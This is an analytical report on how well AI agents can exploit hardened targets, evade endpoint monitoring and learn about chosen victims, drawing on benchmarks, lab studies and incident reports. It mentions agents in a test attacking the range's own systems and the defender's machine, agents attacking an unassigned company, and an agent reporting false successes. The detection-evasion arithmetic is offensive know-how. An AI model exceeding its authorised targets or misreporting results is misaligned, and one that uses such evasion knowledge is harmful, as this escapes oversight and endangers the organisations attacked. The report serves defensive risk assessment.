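The most quoted result is the startling jump from 2 to 181 on Firefox within one generation of models, but that test was run without the sandbox, so it was not an attack on Firefox as people use it. The first Linux result covers only 40 flaws, which Mythos Preview itself chose from a list of 100 as the most likely to be exploitable, and the two exploits that Anthropic published need a permission that most hardened machines deny.

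The ExploitGym score is low for a test with the protections off. However, according to METR's account of the Hugging Face break-in, 30 to 40 percent of the tasks can't be solved through the specified flaw. If that also holds for Anthropic's run, Mythos Preview's 17 percent score amounts to 25 to 29 percent of the solvable tasks. It also captured the hidden flag in another 69 tasks by exploiting a different flaw. The scoring excludes these, though a real attacker would count them as successes.

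ExploitBench is the most useful of these tests for this question because Lee and Brumley kept V8's own sandbox and its other protections on. They used a program to grade each attempt in 16 steps, from reaching the flawed code to running arbitrary commands, which shows where each model stopped. The eight publicly available models they tested could routinely trigger a crash, but almost all of them then got stuck at the sandbox. In the main test, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got past it, and only on one flaw. Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, took full control of V8 on 18 of the 41 flaws under the same conditions. The kind of flaw largely determined how far the public models got but hardly mattered for Mythos Preview, which suggests that the public models had learned a few easy patterns while Mythos Preview had a more general skill.

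Lee and Brumley made the task easier than a real attack in several ways, though. The agent receives the patch, which shows where the flaw is. It also has the exact version of the program, can rebuild it, and can submit any number of attempts within 300 rounds of work. The grading program does change the memory layout between runs, so an exploit that relies on one lucky layout fails. A top score therefore shows that an exploit is fairly robust in the lab, but not that it would work on a stranger's machine at the first attempt. Controlling V8 is also roughly equivalent to controlling one browser tab, and an attacker would need further flaws to reach the rest of the computer.

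Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), published in October, describes five complete attack chains that a newer, unreleased research model built over the preceding months. The Chrome chain used four flaws. The first two gave control of the part of the browser that displays a page, the third revealed where things were in memory, and the fourth let the attack escape the outer sandbox. The chain worked on an ordinary Mac within seconds of a page loading, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026).

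Another of the five chains gives full control of a Linux machine over the network, with no login. About six months earlier, in April, Mythos Preview had found many flaws that it could trigger from the network, but Linux's layered protections kept it from exploiting any of them. The new exploit works only on servers that accept a type of connection called multipath TCP. Other chains in the set have limits too. The Android attack requires the thief to have the phone in hand, and the Windows attack only knocks a server offline.

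I think these results weaken the second premise. Hardened targets do need chains, but the best models can build them. It's still unclear how often they succeed, because Anthropic published five successes without saying how many attempts were made. As The Hacker News points out, outsiders also can't check how much a person helped. Anthropic says the work took "little human involvement" but doesn't say who did what. In April its researchers gave more detail about one browser attack, saying the model built the first parts alone and then people worked with it to extend the chain to the operating system.

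An attacker can prepare the exploit with an expert the week before the order to start, which makes the need for this kind of human help less limiting. But it is a serious limitation for a system like exploit_agent, which drafts its exploits as new patches appear and has no expert to consult.

Popular hardened products are nearly the same everywhere, which is a weakness because attackers can reuse exploits. An exploit built in a lab for the current version of Chrome on a Mac should need little change to work on other Macs running that version. Custom web portals may be far less secure, but they differ from one another, so an exploit written for one may fail on another.

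### What a failed attempt costs

A failed exploit does an attacker little harm if the flaw is an n-day and any victim will do. The third premise is about zero-days and chosen targets, where a crash may lead an investigator to the flaw and make it useless everywhere.

Cheng and colleagues make the same point: attackers may get only one attempt with an exploit, so stability is often critical. In an example they give, the publicly known exploits for one V8 flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who co-wrote ExploitBench, had once discussed the approach the model used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. The benchmark's creators picked this flaw for closer study, so this one result is weak evidence of how reliable AI-written exploits are on average, but it is some evidence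 against the idea that they are inherently unreliable.

Attackers can also test their exploits before using them. In May, Google reported that some were trying out AI agents on deliberately vulnerable systems, apparently to make their exploits more reliable. It had also seen APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Testing is less useful when the test system differs from the target, so it helps much more against standard software than against an unusual network.

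If flaws became plentiful, losing one would matter less to an attacker. Anthropic said in The Hacker News that it had reported 62 serious Chrome flaws to Google, including 13 that allowed an escape from the browser's sandbox. An attacker with those 13 could have lost a few and still had others, but Anthropic found them first, and Google has patched all 62. Whether the third premise fails therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders get to use the strongest models first, and on how quickly patches follow. In April, over 99 percent of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched.

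### Exploits in attackers' hands

Google's May report also described the first zero-day exploit that its analysts believe an attacker built with AI. Several well-known criminals had planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit let an intruder skip the second login step, such as entering a code from a phone, in a popular web-based tool for administering computers. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped, partly because the code was full of textbook explanations and contained an invented severity score. Google worked with the tool's developer to disclose the flaw, and thinks this may have stopped the attack before it began.

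The flaw was one of logic, so the exploit did not have to defeat any memory protections. The developers had written in an exception that trusted something it should not have. An exploit for a logic flaw can be very dependable because it doesn't depend on where things sit in memory and seldom crashes anything. The second premise doesn't account for this route around hardening, and Google thinks language models are good at finding such contradictions. However, the intruder still needed a valid username and password, and Google adds that models struggle with the complicated permission rules of large companies.

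Sceptics can point to the hundreds of supposed exploits that followed the PHP patches of October 21. Most of them failed, and Otto reports that AI had probably written them. If most AI-written exploits fail even in the lab, it seems premature to expect them to work on hardened targets.

But anyone can ask a chatbot for an exploit and post the result untested, so the published exploits mostly reflect the least careful users. An attacker needs only one that works and has little reason to publish it. At least one group had such an exploit by October 25. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes how a suspected China-linked attacker used a pair of PHP flaws, apparently the same two, to break into firewalls. Dream, the security company that discovered the operation, found a private exploit first developed in a lab for one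 firewall product. The attacker combined it with a Linux flaw disclosed in May to gain full control.

Dream's evidence of AI use is circumstantial. The attacker had installed Claude Code and an AI hacking tool that ran on two Chinese models, and nearly 40 scripts looked machine-written in style. This supports the claim that AI assisted the attack, but doesn't establish whether the AI or the attacker solved the hard parts. Attackers also used the PHP flaws to reach password data at a European government body, again with signs that they used AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026).

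Counts of exploited zero-days don't settle whether AI-written exploits work reliably on hardened targets, although an attacker who uses a zero-day has an exploit that works on somebody. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why Google's count rose to 22 in August, from an average of 11 a month earlier in the year. If zero-days arrived independently at 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would come about once in 440 months. However, they do not arrive independently, because a single attack on a hardened product may use three or four at once, and each counts separately.

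AI is one of several possible causes of the rise. Defenders may be using their own AI tools to detect a larger share of attacks. Attackers may be using up their hoarded zero-days before someone else's model finds the same flaws. August may also turn out to be an outlier.

In September, Google attributed this year's rise in exploitation to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into exploits, "rather than a flood of new zero-days", as Greig (2026) reported in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. Google counted 141 exploited flaws of all kinds from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025. If it counted the same way in both periods, zero-days rose by about half, from 8 a month to 12, while n-days doubled, from under 3 a month to about 5. In one case, attackers were using a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure. A security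 company's AI agent had found that flaw before the attacks began.

The n-day trend fits Herbert-Voss's ten-hour figure and means more risk for anyone who patches slowly. It is much weaker evidence about hardened targets, which by definition have the patch.

### An exploit that works 2 percent of the time

Suppose an exploit succeeds 2 percent of the time. An attacker who tries it on 10,000 exposed servers can expect about 200 victims, which makes it profitable. The same exploit is almost useless to an attacker who wants one particular server, because it will fail 98 percent of the time.

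Whether the second attacker can improve the odds by trying again depends on why the exploit fails. It may work every time on the 2 percent of servers that have the right version and settings, and never on the rest. Retrying it on the chosen server is then pointless, because the exploit isn't portable. Or it may have a 2 percent chance on any server, because it depends on luck with the memory layout. In that case, 35 attempts would give an even chance of getting in, provided that the server restarts after every crash and nobody investigates the crashes. On a defended target, somebody probably would investigate. Published success rates usually don't distinguish these cases.

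The firewall attack in October shows how an attacker can deal with the first kind of failure. The attacker found about 19,000 firewalls whose control pages were open to the internet, and around 5,000 of them answered a request for their version. The attacker narrowed these to 240 that were in four countries and ran a suitable version, then gained control of 25. That is 0.13 percent of the firewalls first found but 10 percent of the 240, and most of the improvement came from choosing victims to suit the exploit.

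None of the 25 was a hardened target, since each exposed its control page and was still open to both flaws. But three belonged to a network affiliated with the US government, and the attacker concentrated on those once inside. Attacking many targets can therefore produce valuable victims without a reliable exploit, as long as the attacker is willing to choose from those that turn out to be vulnerable. At the same success rate, an attacker who needed one particular firewall from the list of 240 would have failed nine times in ten.

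## Whether an AI operator can avoid or outrun detection

A working exploit gets an attacker onto one machine. On a defended network, software then logs much of what the attacker does, and someone may be watching the logs. Suppose an AI agent has taken over the accounting firm's upload portal and is trying to reach the tax records on the file server, but the firm now runs endpoint detection and response (EDR) software and pays a company to monitor it. Whether the agent gets the tax records depends on how much suspicious activity it generates and how quickly anyone responds.

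### From a recorded action to an isolated machine

EDR software records which programs start on a machine, which files they open, which other machines they contact and which accounts log in. It raises an alert when this activity matches a rule or departs from a model of normal behaviour. The alerts go to a security operations centre, where an analyst decides which are false alarms and which are urgent. If an alert looks like an intrusion, the analyst can isolate the machine from the network or suspend the account involved. Some products do this automatically.

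An attacker can slip through at each of these steps. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, cite a study in which three vendors' detection rules covered only about half of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue of attack methods. In another, researchers ran four imitations of sophisticated attacks against eleven commercial products, and most of the products neither blocked nor recorded the majority of the attacks. (Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which sells an automated penetration tester and so benefits if EDR looks leaky, but other researchers did these studies.)

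Analysts miss more attacks during triage. A four-year study cited by Prinos and Brush found that analysts faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which about 0.01 percent, or roughly two to 13 a day, belonged to true attacks. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software also tends to split a long intrusion into separate alerts, and a single alert seldom provides enough evidence for the software to act.

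### Staying silent, looking ordinary and finishing first

People who say that an AI can or can't "evade detection" may mean any of three things. The AI might be able to work without triggering an alert. It might trigger an alert but pass for a legitimate user, as when one account opens 4,000 tax files and the analyst decides that an employee is preparing for an audit. Or it might work so fast that, even if the analyst recognises the attack as soon as the alert appears, the records have already been copied out of the network.

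Evidence about one of these abilities is of little use in judging the others. An agent that raises hundreds of alerts has failed to stay silent, but it may still finish before defenders stop it. Speed also requires the least knowledge of the victim, since an agent can be fast without knowing what the victim considers normal.

Defenders who doubt that AI can cope with monitoring mostly argue that it makes too much noise. An automated operator tries many things that fail, and monitoring tools look for failed logins and scans. The alerts pile up around the same few machines and accounts until a person or a defensive program connects them and cuts the attacker off. An attacker who wanted this particular victim must then start again while somebody is watching.

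The arithmetic supports the claim about noise. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions, each with a 1 percent chance of raising an alert. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. To get that down to 10 percent, the agent would have to cut the risk of each action to about 0.05 percent, or else reach the tax records in ten actions. A skilled human might manage ten. This is why wasted effort hurts an agent even when computing is cheap. (Real alerts aren't independent. A rule may go off every time an agent repeats the same clumsy action, or never, so the true figure could be well above or below 87 percent.)

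The reply is that an alert alone does not stop an attack. If the monitoring company needs two hours to respond and the attack takes thirty minutes, the agent will have had the records for at least ninety minutes before anyone isolates the file server. The table gives the chance that the attacker finishes, assuming 200 evenly spaced actions and a team that acts on the first alert.

| Time from alert to isolation | Attack lasting 30 minutes | Attack lasting 12 hours |
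|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 14% | 13% |
| 10 minutes | 26% | 14% |
| 20 minutes | 51% | 14% |
| 2 hours | 100% | 19% |

Both attacks are equally noisy, but a two-hour response stops the slow one about four times in five and never stops the fast one. The table also overstates the defender's chances, because it assumes the team always acts on the first alert, and few teams do. If analysts recognise only one real alert in ten, the chance that 200 actions produce an alert they act on falls from 87 percent to 18 percent, and the agent will usually succeed however quickly the team can isolate a machine.

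The two sides can agree that AI operators are easy to detect and still disagree about whether that matters, because they assume different response times. The argument that an AI can finish before defenders respond is strongest for the many organisations where nobody looks at alerts overnight, and much weaker for a bank whose software isolates machines within a minute.

### Attackers against defending agents

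Most tests of AI attackers leave out the defender. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacker on the same networks with and without AI agents defending them. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.6, which predates Mythos Preview. The defending agents could tighten settings, read the monitoring system's alerts, change passwords and block connections. The attacker scored by capturing flags within an hour on the networks of 6 and 30 machines, and by taking full control of machines on the other two.

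| Network | No defender | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | A smaller model defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 to 4, depending on where the defenders sat | 0 to 4 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 to 21 | 0 to 20 |
| One company, about 20 machines | 11 of 13 machines found, in 4 hours 11 minutes | 6 of 13, in 12 hours 9 minutes | 11 of 13, in 4 hours 45 minutes |
| Two organisations, about 15 machines | 16 machines, in about 48 hours over several sessions | 0, in 6 hours 53 minutes | 0, in 4 hours 39 minutes |

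The zeros on the networks of 6 and 30 machines have little to do with detection. The researchers put a defender on every machine, or gave one defender administrator access to all of them, and the defenders closed the ways in before the attacker could use them. On the 30-machine network, they did this by making every server unreachable, and no company could keep its own website unreachable for long. A defender on only one machine helped much less, because the attacker went through an identical machine next to it.

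Events on the network of two organisations come closest to the sequence that defenders describe. The attacker's scans set off 4,157 alerts. The Opus defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and had shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the remaining six hours trying and failing to get back in.

However, the fall from 16 machines to none exaggerates what the defender achieved. The attacker that faced no defender had about 48 hours, and it took only three machines in its first session of about four hours. The attacker also took no machines when the smaller model was defending, even though that model never detected it, because strong passwords and other existing protections held without the model's help.

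On the single company's network, the Opus defender took about two hours to detect the attacker and never contained it. The defender had changed passwords across the network but had not secured the monitoring system, where the attacker found a new administrator password and used it to take over the domain. The fall from 11 machines to 6 is also weak evidence, and less persuasive than the tripling of the time, because an earlier undefended session had ended at 6 too, after some machines crashed.

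On that network, the smaller model noticed the attacker within about 20 minutes, far sooner than Opus did, but it did not change the passwords the attacker was using and later locked itself out of the network. The attacker did as well as if nobody had been defending. Early detection did not help because the response missed the route the attacker was taking.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had told the attacker to be stealthy, but it still scanned and guessed passwords on a scale that the defenders could hardly miss. The researchers therefore think their results overstate how well defenders would do against a quieter opponent. On the one-company and two-organisation networks, the defenders also knew the layout, held the administrator passwords and started half an hour early. A real company has years to prepare, but it seldom knows when an attack will begin. Most conditions were run only once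 or twice, so luck could account for a good part of the differences.

A larger test from June supports the same conclusion about noise. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave six AI systems an entry point to eight simulated company networks, with two hours and 500 steps for each attempt. Of the 156 internal machines, 113 were dead ends. Some networks had antivirus software, and some had a simulated defender that reacted to failed logins and noisy scans. The test also included honeypots, decoys that no employee has a reason to touch, so any contact suggests an intruder.

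The best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, completed 31.7 percent of the tasks inside these networks on average, and 46.3 percent when the researchers told it where the weaknesses were. These figures pool networks with and without defences, so they are not success rates against a defender. GPT-5.5 solved 43.9 percent of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, so it often failed at tasks it could complete on another try. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 15.0 percent and solved 22.0 percent of the tasks in at least one attempt, excluding 12 attempts that it refused on safety grounds.

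Antivirus software did not reliably stop the agents, which could quickly regain access after it removed a program they had planted. But the agents kept touching honeypots and leaving warnings in the logs. An attacker can make up for unreliability by trying again, as the previous section described, but on a monitored network every failed attempt gives defenders more evidence of the attack.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) may eventually supply better data. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, AISI acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for raising alerts, and promised ranges with monitoring, EDR and live incident response. In May, AISI still listed performance against defended company systems among the things its evidence did not show, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding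 past earlier projections*. AISI staff have also used models to look for flaws in a staging copy of the institute's own defended cloud platform, and found a misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Nobody was trying to stop the models during that search.

### What automatic isolation costs

If a two-hour response is too slow, a company could let software isolate machines as soon as an alert appears, but false alarms are the obstacle. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) measured their effect in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, using a network of 37 virtual machines, some of which had simulated employees sending email and opening files.

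An automated tool called Lore attacked the network for two hours at a time. Lore chooses its actions with machine-learning models and hand-written rules, so the test is better evidence about automated defence than about attackers that run on language models. A defender could only switch a machine off or cut it off from other parts of the network. The defender lost points for each machine that the attacker controlled and each machine that the defender took out of service. The researchers ran 134 of these attacks with an automated defender or no defender, and five people with experience of reading logs also tried defending the network. The table gives the average points lost when Lore explored widely and the simulated employees were at work.

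| Defender | Cost of the attack | Cost of the defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Simple rule that acts on every relevant alert | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Learning agent | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Learning agent trained with false alarms | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

The simple rule and the first learning agent limited the attack about as well as people did, but they disrupted the network roughly ten times as much. Both were worse overall than leaving the attacker alone. Only the agent that had practised with false alarms beat the rule. People still did far better than that agent, mainly because they ignored alerts that didn't matter.

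When Lore targeted one particular machine, doing nothing lost 2,883 points, slightly fewer than the 2,956 that people lost on average. This was because this attacker took over few valuable machines and the scoring penalized downtime heavily. Every automated defender lost at least twice as many points. The simple rule's losses against this attacker doubled, from 4,721 to 9,525, once the simulated employees started working.

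Two people faced the wide-ranging attacker and three faced the focused one, so the human averages are rough. Weighting downtime differently would also change the ranking. But the experiment gives a good reason why an organisation might respond slowly. A hospital that isolates the wrong server can harm patients, so it may wait for a person to check first, which gives a fast attacker the time it needs. Prinos and Brush note that Microsoft advises customers to monitor new blocking rules for 30 days and add exceptions for legitimate programs before enforcing them.

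Commercial security products can nevertheless respond aggressively. Prinos and Brush ran Horizon3.ai's penetration-testing tool against an eight-machine Windows network protected by Microsoft Defender, whose automatic response was left at its default setting of full automation. In early trials, Defender isolated machines, restricted accounts and stopped the tool from stealing credentials or moving between machines. The tool achieved almost nothing in several consecutive runs.

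This result supports the defenders' claim that alerts accumulate. Defender reacted so strongly because alerts from earlier runs had already marked the machines as high risk, and the researchers had to clear those alerts to keep them from affecting each new test. An attacker who keeps returning to the same target may therefore meet a stronger response each time, but a first attack on a quiet network has no earlier alerts to add to.

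Defending agents with better judgement could reduce the burden of false alarms, but general-purpose models, at least, still need to improve. SecurityBrief US reports that current frontier models fell well short of working as stand-alone defenders in a benchmark from the security company Simbian.

### Noise in real attacks

Attackers' tools resemble the ones in the laboratory. Otto reports that, according to Google, current tools trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces even when they succeed on their own. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns tracked by Unit 42 in which attackers' agents used standard tools but left distinctive traces.

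Some of these traces show that an AI was at work. *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts* (Trent, 2026) cites JadePuffer, an operation that many observers described as the first ransomware attack run entirely by an AI agent. Investigators recovered scripts from it with long comments explaining why the agent had chosen certain databases. Human attackers rarely write down such explanations. Trent regards such comments as a reliable sign of an autonomous agent and urges defenders to hunt for them. They are more useful for reconstructing an attack than for stopping one, because a defender has to find and read the script first.

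AI agents have been noisy both in incident reports, which are skewed towards careless attackers, and in laboratory studies, where researchers can see everything an agent does. Most current AI operators are therefore very likely bad at avoiding detection, though a few well-built ones could have gone unnoticed.

Defenders have not always stopped noisy attacks in time. Hugging Face's monitoring flagged the break-in, but the company took about two days to shut out hundreds of agents. The PaperCut attacker gained domain administrator rights at one organisation within minutes, before most human teams could have opened the first alert.

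Criminals have good reason to exploit speed. ITPro quotes a prediction that they "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to", and Google now issues guidance on what it calls "machine-speed intrusions". Detection therefore does little to delay the weak-target milestone. It is a bigger obstacle to the chosen-target milestone, though how much bigger depends at least as much on the victim's response time as on the attacker's skill. Someone who expects companies to automate isolation safely within two years should give a later date for that milestone than someone who expects them to keep waiting for an analyst.

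Speed helps an agent less in a campaign that runs for months than in a single intrusion. The agent can outrun the response at each victim and still leave the same traces at all of them. Once one victim's investigators publish those traces, the next target may block the attack before it starts.

### Whether AI loosens the subversive trilemma

Attackers faced a trade-off between speed and stealth before AI. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argued that a cyber operation that gains speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the other two. Intensity is the size of the effect, and control includes staying hidden and avoiding unintended effects. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in 2017, spread within hours and did billions of dollars of damage, but it also hit companies around the world, including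 some in Russia.

AI has clearly made attacks faster, but the evidence so far suggests that attackers can't yet have that speed without giving up control. Besides being noisy, agents stray from their intended targets. In tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, when defenders blocked the attacking agents, some of them attacked the systems that ran the test range and the defender's own machine, until the researchers explicitly put these off limits. OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. A criminal who robs whichever firms prove weak can tolerate this, but it would be much harder to accept for an intelligence service that wants to read a ministry's email for a year, or to damage one power plant without starting a wider conflict.

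AI could still make the trilemma matter less by making slow operations cheaper. Careful operations are expensive because they occupy skilled people for months. If agents could do that work unattended, an attacker could run a hundred slow operations at once. Each would still trade speed for control, but the attacker wouldn't need any of them to be quick.

This would require agents that can work quietly for weeks, but the ones in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* had trouble in sessions longer than eight hours. The attacker's record of its own work outgrew the model's context window, and the harness lost passwords and notes when it compressed the record. The agent then scanned the same machines again, and each repeated scan is another chance to trigger an alert. Saving findings to files reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Newer models and harnesses may well do better.

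## Whether an AI can learn enough about a chosen target

An agent is less likely to set off an alert if it knows where the accounting firm keeps its tax records and can go straight to them instead of searching. Knowledge of the victim therefore matters far more in a targeted attack than in an opportunistic one.

Attackers gather this knowledge through reconnaissance, but much of what is called reconnaissance is only scanning. A scan shows which machines answer on a network and which software versions they run. Scanning works the same way on every victim, and programs have done it for decades. Target-specific reconnaissance finds out which of one organisation's systems matter, who has access to them, what normal activity looks like, and what would achieve the attacker's goal. A scan of the accounting firm reveals a file server, but not that the firm files the politician's tax returns under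 the name of a holding company, that only two employees can open the folder, or that both would notice if somebody opened it on a Sunday.

### Outside, people and inside

An attacker can learn some of this from public pages. The firm's website lists its partners, a job advert names the accounting software, and a conference programme shows which partner advises politicians. Nobody at the firm is likely to notice a stranger reading them.

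Other knowledge comes from people. A receptionist may tell a caller which employee handles a certain client, and an employee who believes a fake email may reply with a password. Sending such an email is called phishing, or spear phishing if the attacker has tailored it to one recipient.

The rest exists only inside the network: where the records are, which permissions still work, who approves what, and what normal activity looks like in the logs. Unless an employee reveals it, an attacker has to break in to learn any of it, and somebody may be watching while they do.

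### The argument that this stays slow and human

Someone who expects this work to remain slow and human can argue that most of the knowledge is undocumented and differs at every organisation, so learning one company's habits helps an agent little with the next. Because nobody publishes this knowledge, it is also missing from the text used to train AI models. On this view, an AI must get in and watch, perhaps for weeks, as a human intruder does.

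SpecterOps (2026), a security company whose software maps which accounts can reach which machines, supports the claim about documentation. Its chief technology officer, Jared Atkinson, writes that many organisations can't accurately describe their own identity systems, which record who has an account and what each account may do. A team that takes over a ten-year-old system inherits hundreds of thousands of decisions. Most are undocumented, and many of the people who made them have left. In Atkinson's example, a company that follows the card industry's security rules should keep the machines that handle card data in one defined zone, but acquisitions and migrations often leave them scattered across the network. If the company has never recorded where those machines are, an attacker can't find them by stealing its documents.

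Atkinson is nevertheless optimistic that AI can make sense of this disorder. A large organisation may have billions of attack paths, meaning chains of accounts and permissions that lead from a first foothold to something valuable. He writes that no human analyst can keep track of them all, but that AI can analyse them at the necessary speed and scale. His company wants to use that ability for defence, but it would also help an intruder, who needs only one path that the defenders don't know about.

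An AI may also be able to work out undocumented procedures from the traces people leave when they follow them. Even if Maria's role in approving refunds isn't in any manual at the accounting firm, it would be obvious from four hundred emails in which colleagues ask her to approve refunds. A model could read a year of the firm's mail in a small fraction of the time a human intruder would need.

This reply assumes that the agent is already inside and can open the mail, and opening a year of it is the kind of unusual activity that monitoring software is built to detect. A map of permissions isn't enough either. Atkinson points out that real intruders take whichever path works, given which passwords are within reach and which systems somebody monitors, rather than the shortest one on the map. He gives no measurements of how bad this disorder is or how much AI can help, and he had reason to stress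 both, because his company sells tools for sorting out the disorder and he was announcing a partnership with OpenAI.

### Starting from an address

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, tested how far an agent gets with no knowledge of its target. They built 300 servers, each running one service with a publicly known flaw and either one or three up-to-date services as distractions. They gave 19 models, the newest from December 2025, a server's network address, standard hacking tools, and about 40 minutes or 40 steps to take control of the server.

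The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, broke into 69.3 percent of the servers with one extra service as a distraction and 68.7 percent of those with three. The weakest broke into 10.7 percent of the servers with three. The scoring was somewhat generous, since a model had three attempts at each server and needed to succeed only once. But the extra services hardly lowered the best models' success rates, and models with better general abilities broke into more servers, so newer ones would probably score higher.

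Gemini's training data ended in January 2025, yet it exploited a flaw disclosed that April, which weakens the argument about training data. Metasploit, one of its tools, contained a ready-made exploit, and the model matched it to what its scan had found. A model can evidently use information it first encounters during an attack. However, Metasploit is a public collection of exploits for software that is the same everywhere, and no such collection exists for the habits of one company.

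The 300 servers also had no organisation behind them, so they had no employees and no data that anyone wanted. Each was designed with a way in, and any of them was an acceptable target. Luo and colleagues call the test only a first step, because a damaging attack would also require moving through a network and might meet active defences. Their result is good evidence about the weak-target milestone but very little evidence about the chosen-target one.

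At first sight, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, seem to show that reconnaissance is where AI agents fall short. They report that agents identified only about half of a set of web flaws by themselves, but exploited up to 90 percent once the researchers told them which flaw to use. The 90 percent comes from an agent that also had a library of worked examples, though, and the 50 percent comes from agents without it. The gap nearly disappears in a fair comparison:

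| Average of five agents on 50 flaws | Flaws identified | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Without the library | 54% | 57% |
| With the library | 87% | 75% |

Supplied knowledge helped the agents a great deal, even more in identifying flaws than in exploiting them. But "reconnaissance" in this test meant naming a publicly known flaw, which this report calls scanning.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

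The most realistic comparison with human attackers is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Stanford University. The researchers had ten professional testers and several AI agents look for flaws in a large university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in everyday use. Each tester had an ordinary student's account and up to ten hours. The researchers scored every genuine flaw on how hard it was to find and exploit and how much damage it could do.

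They had also built their own harness, ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others that investigate several leads at once. They ran one version with OpenAI's GPT-5 and another with a mixture of models.

| Rank of 15 | Tester | Genuine flaws / reports | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 / 13 | 111.4 | about $60 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 / 11 | 95.2 | $59 |
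| 3 | Next professional | 8 / 8 | 90.0 | about $60 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 / 11 | 53.2 | $18 |
| 11 | OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-5 | 4 / 7 | 38.6 | not given |
| 15 | CyAgent harness, GPT-5 | 4 / 5 | 19.4 | not given |

The agent that came second cost about as much as a human tester. The cheap version came seventh, and almost half of its reports were false. (Two further agents refused the task, and a third stalled and found nothing.)

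Some of the false reports came from misreading the target. ARTEMIS tried default passwords, received a response code that means "OK", and reported a successful login, when the server had only sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen that immediately. An attacker that made the same mistake would waste further steps trying to use access it didn't have.

ARTEMIS was also worse at recognising which discoveries mattered. Eight of the ten professionals found they could take over Windows machines through a remote-control tool called TinyPilot. ARTEMIS examined the same tool, reported some minor faults in its settings and moved on. It tended to submit a discovery at once instead of investigating further, as the best professionals tended to do.

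Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. It found each of them at least once, but it mostly failed when the researchers told it only which machine to examine. They concluded that its difficulty was in spotting the flaws, not exploiting them. This fits the argument that a lack of knowledge about the target holds agents back. So does the experience of the winning professional, who, according to a footnote, had done a lot of reconnaissance on the network's public side before the researchers supplied a machine to work from. But that is only one person, and ARTEMIS sometimes noticed things that people didn't. It broke into an old server that every professional had missed because their browsers refused to load its outdated login page.

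The comparison leaves out much of what a targeted attacker must learn. The researchers told everyone which parts of the network to test and gave points for flaws anywhere in them, so nobody had to work out whose data was valuable or where it was. They barred phishing, so participants couldn't use it to trick people into revealing information. IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The models are now old, and the agents of December 2026 would very likely score higher on the same network, but they would still be earning points for flaws found anywhere in the test area.

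### Reading a system from inside

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes AISI's two-week search of its own staging platform, which involved something closer to inside knowledge. In one part of the search, an autonomous agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and had to reach information that such a researcher should not be able to read.

One model used less than £150 of computing to find a path to other users' work that needed five independent steps. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but they called it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is good evidence for the reply to the sceptics, because an agent with no special knowledge of the system found a path that the people who built and ran it had not noticed.

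The agents that broke into Hugging Face also found their way through servers that nobody had described to them. AI has therefore learned which accounts and machines give access to which others, at least on modern cloud systems.

Another part of AISI's exercise supports the sceptics. Staff gave a model the platform's source code and asked for a security review, which produced more "high" and "critical" reports than any other method. An experienced engineer then found that many of the problems were less serious than reported or couldn't be exploited in practice. Some were deliberate trade-offs by AISI, and others had a remedy elsewhere in the code that the model had not checked. The source code gave the model the whole design but not the reasons for it, which only the most experienced engineers could supply.

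An intruder often doesn't need the reasons. The autonomous agent could try a path and see whether it worked, which is probably why its results were more reliable than the code review's. But trying paths leaves traces. AISI's basic alerting system missed everything the agent did, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions.

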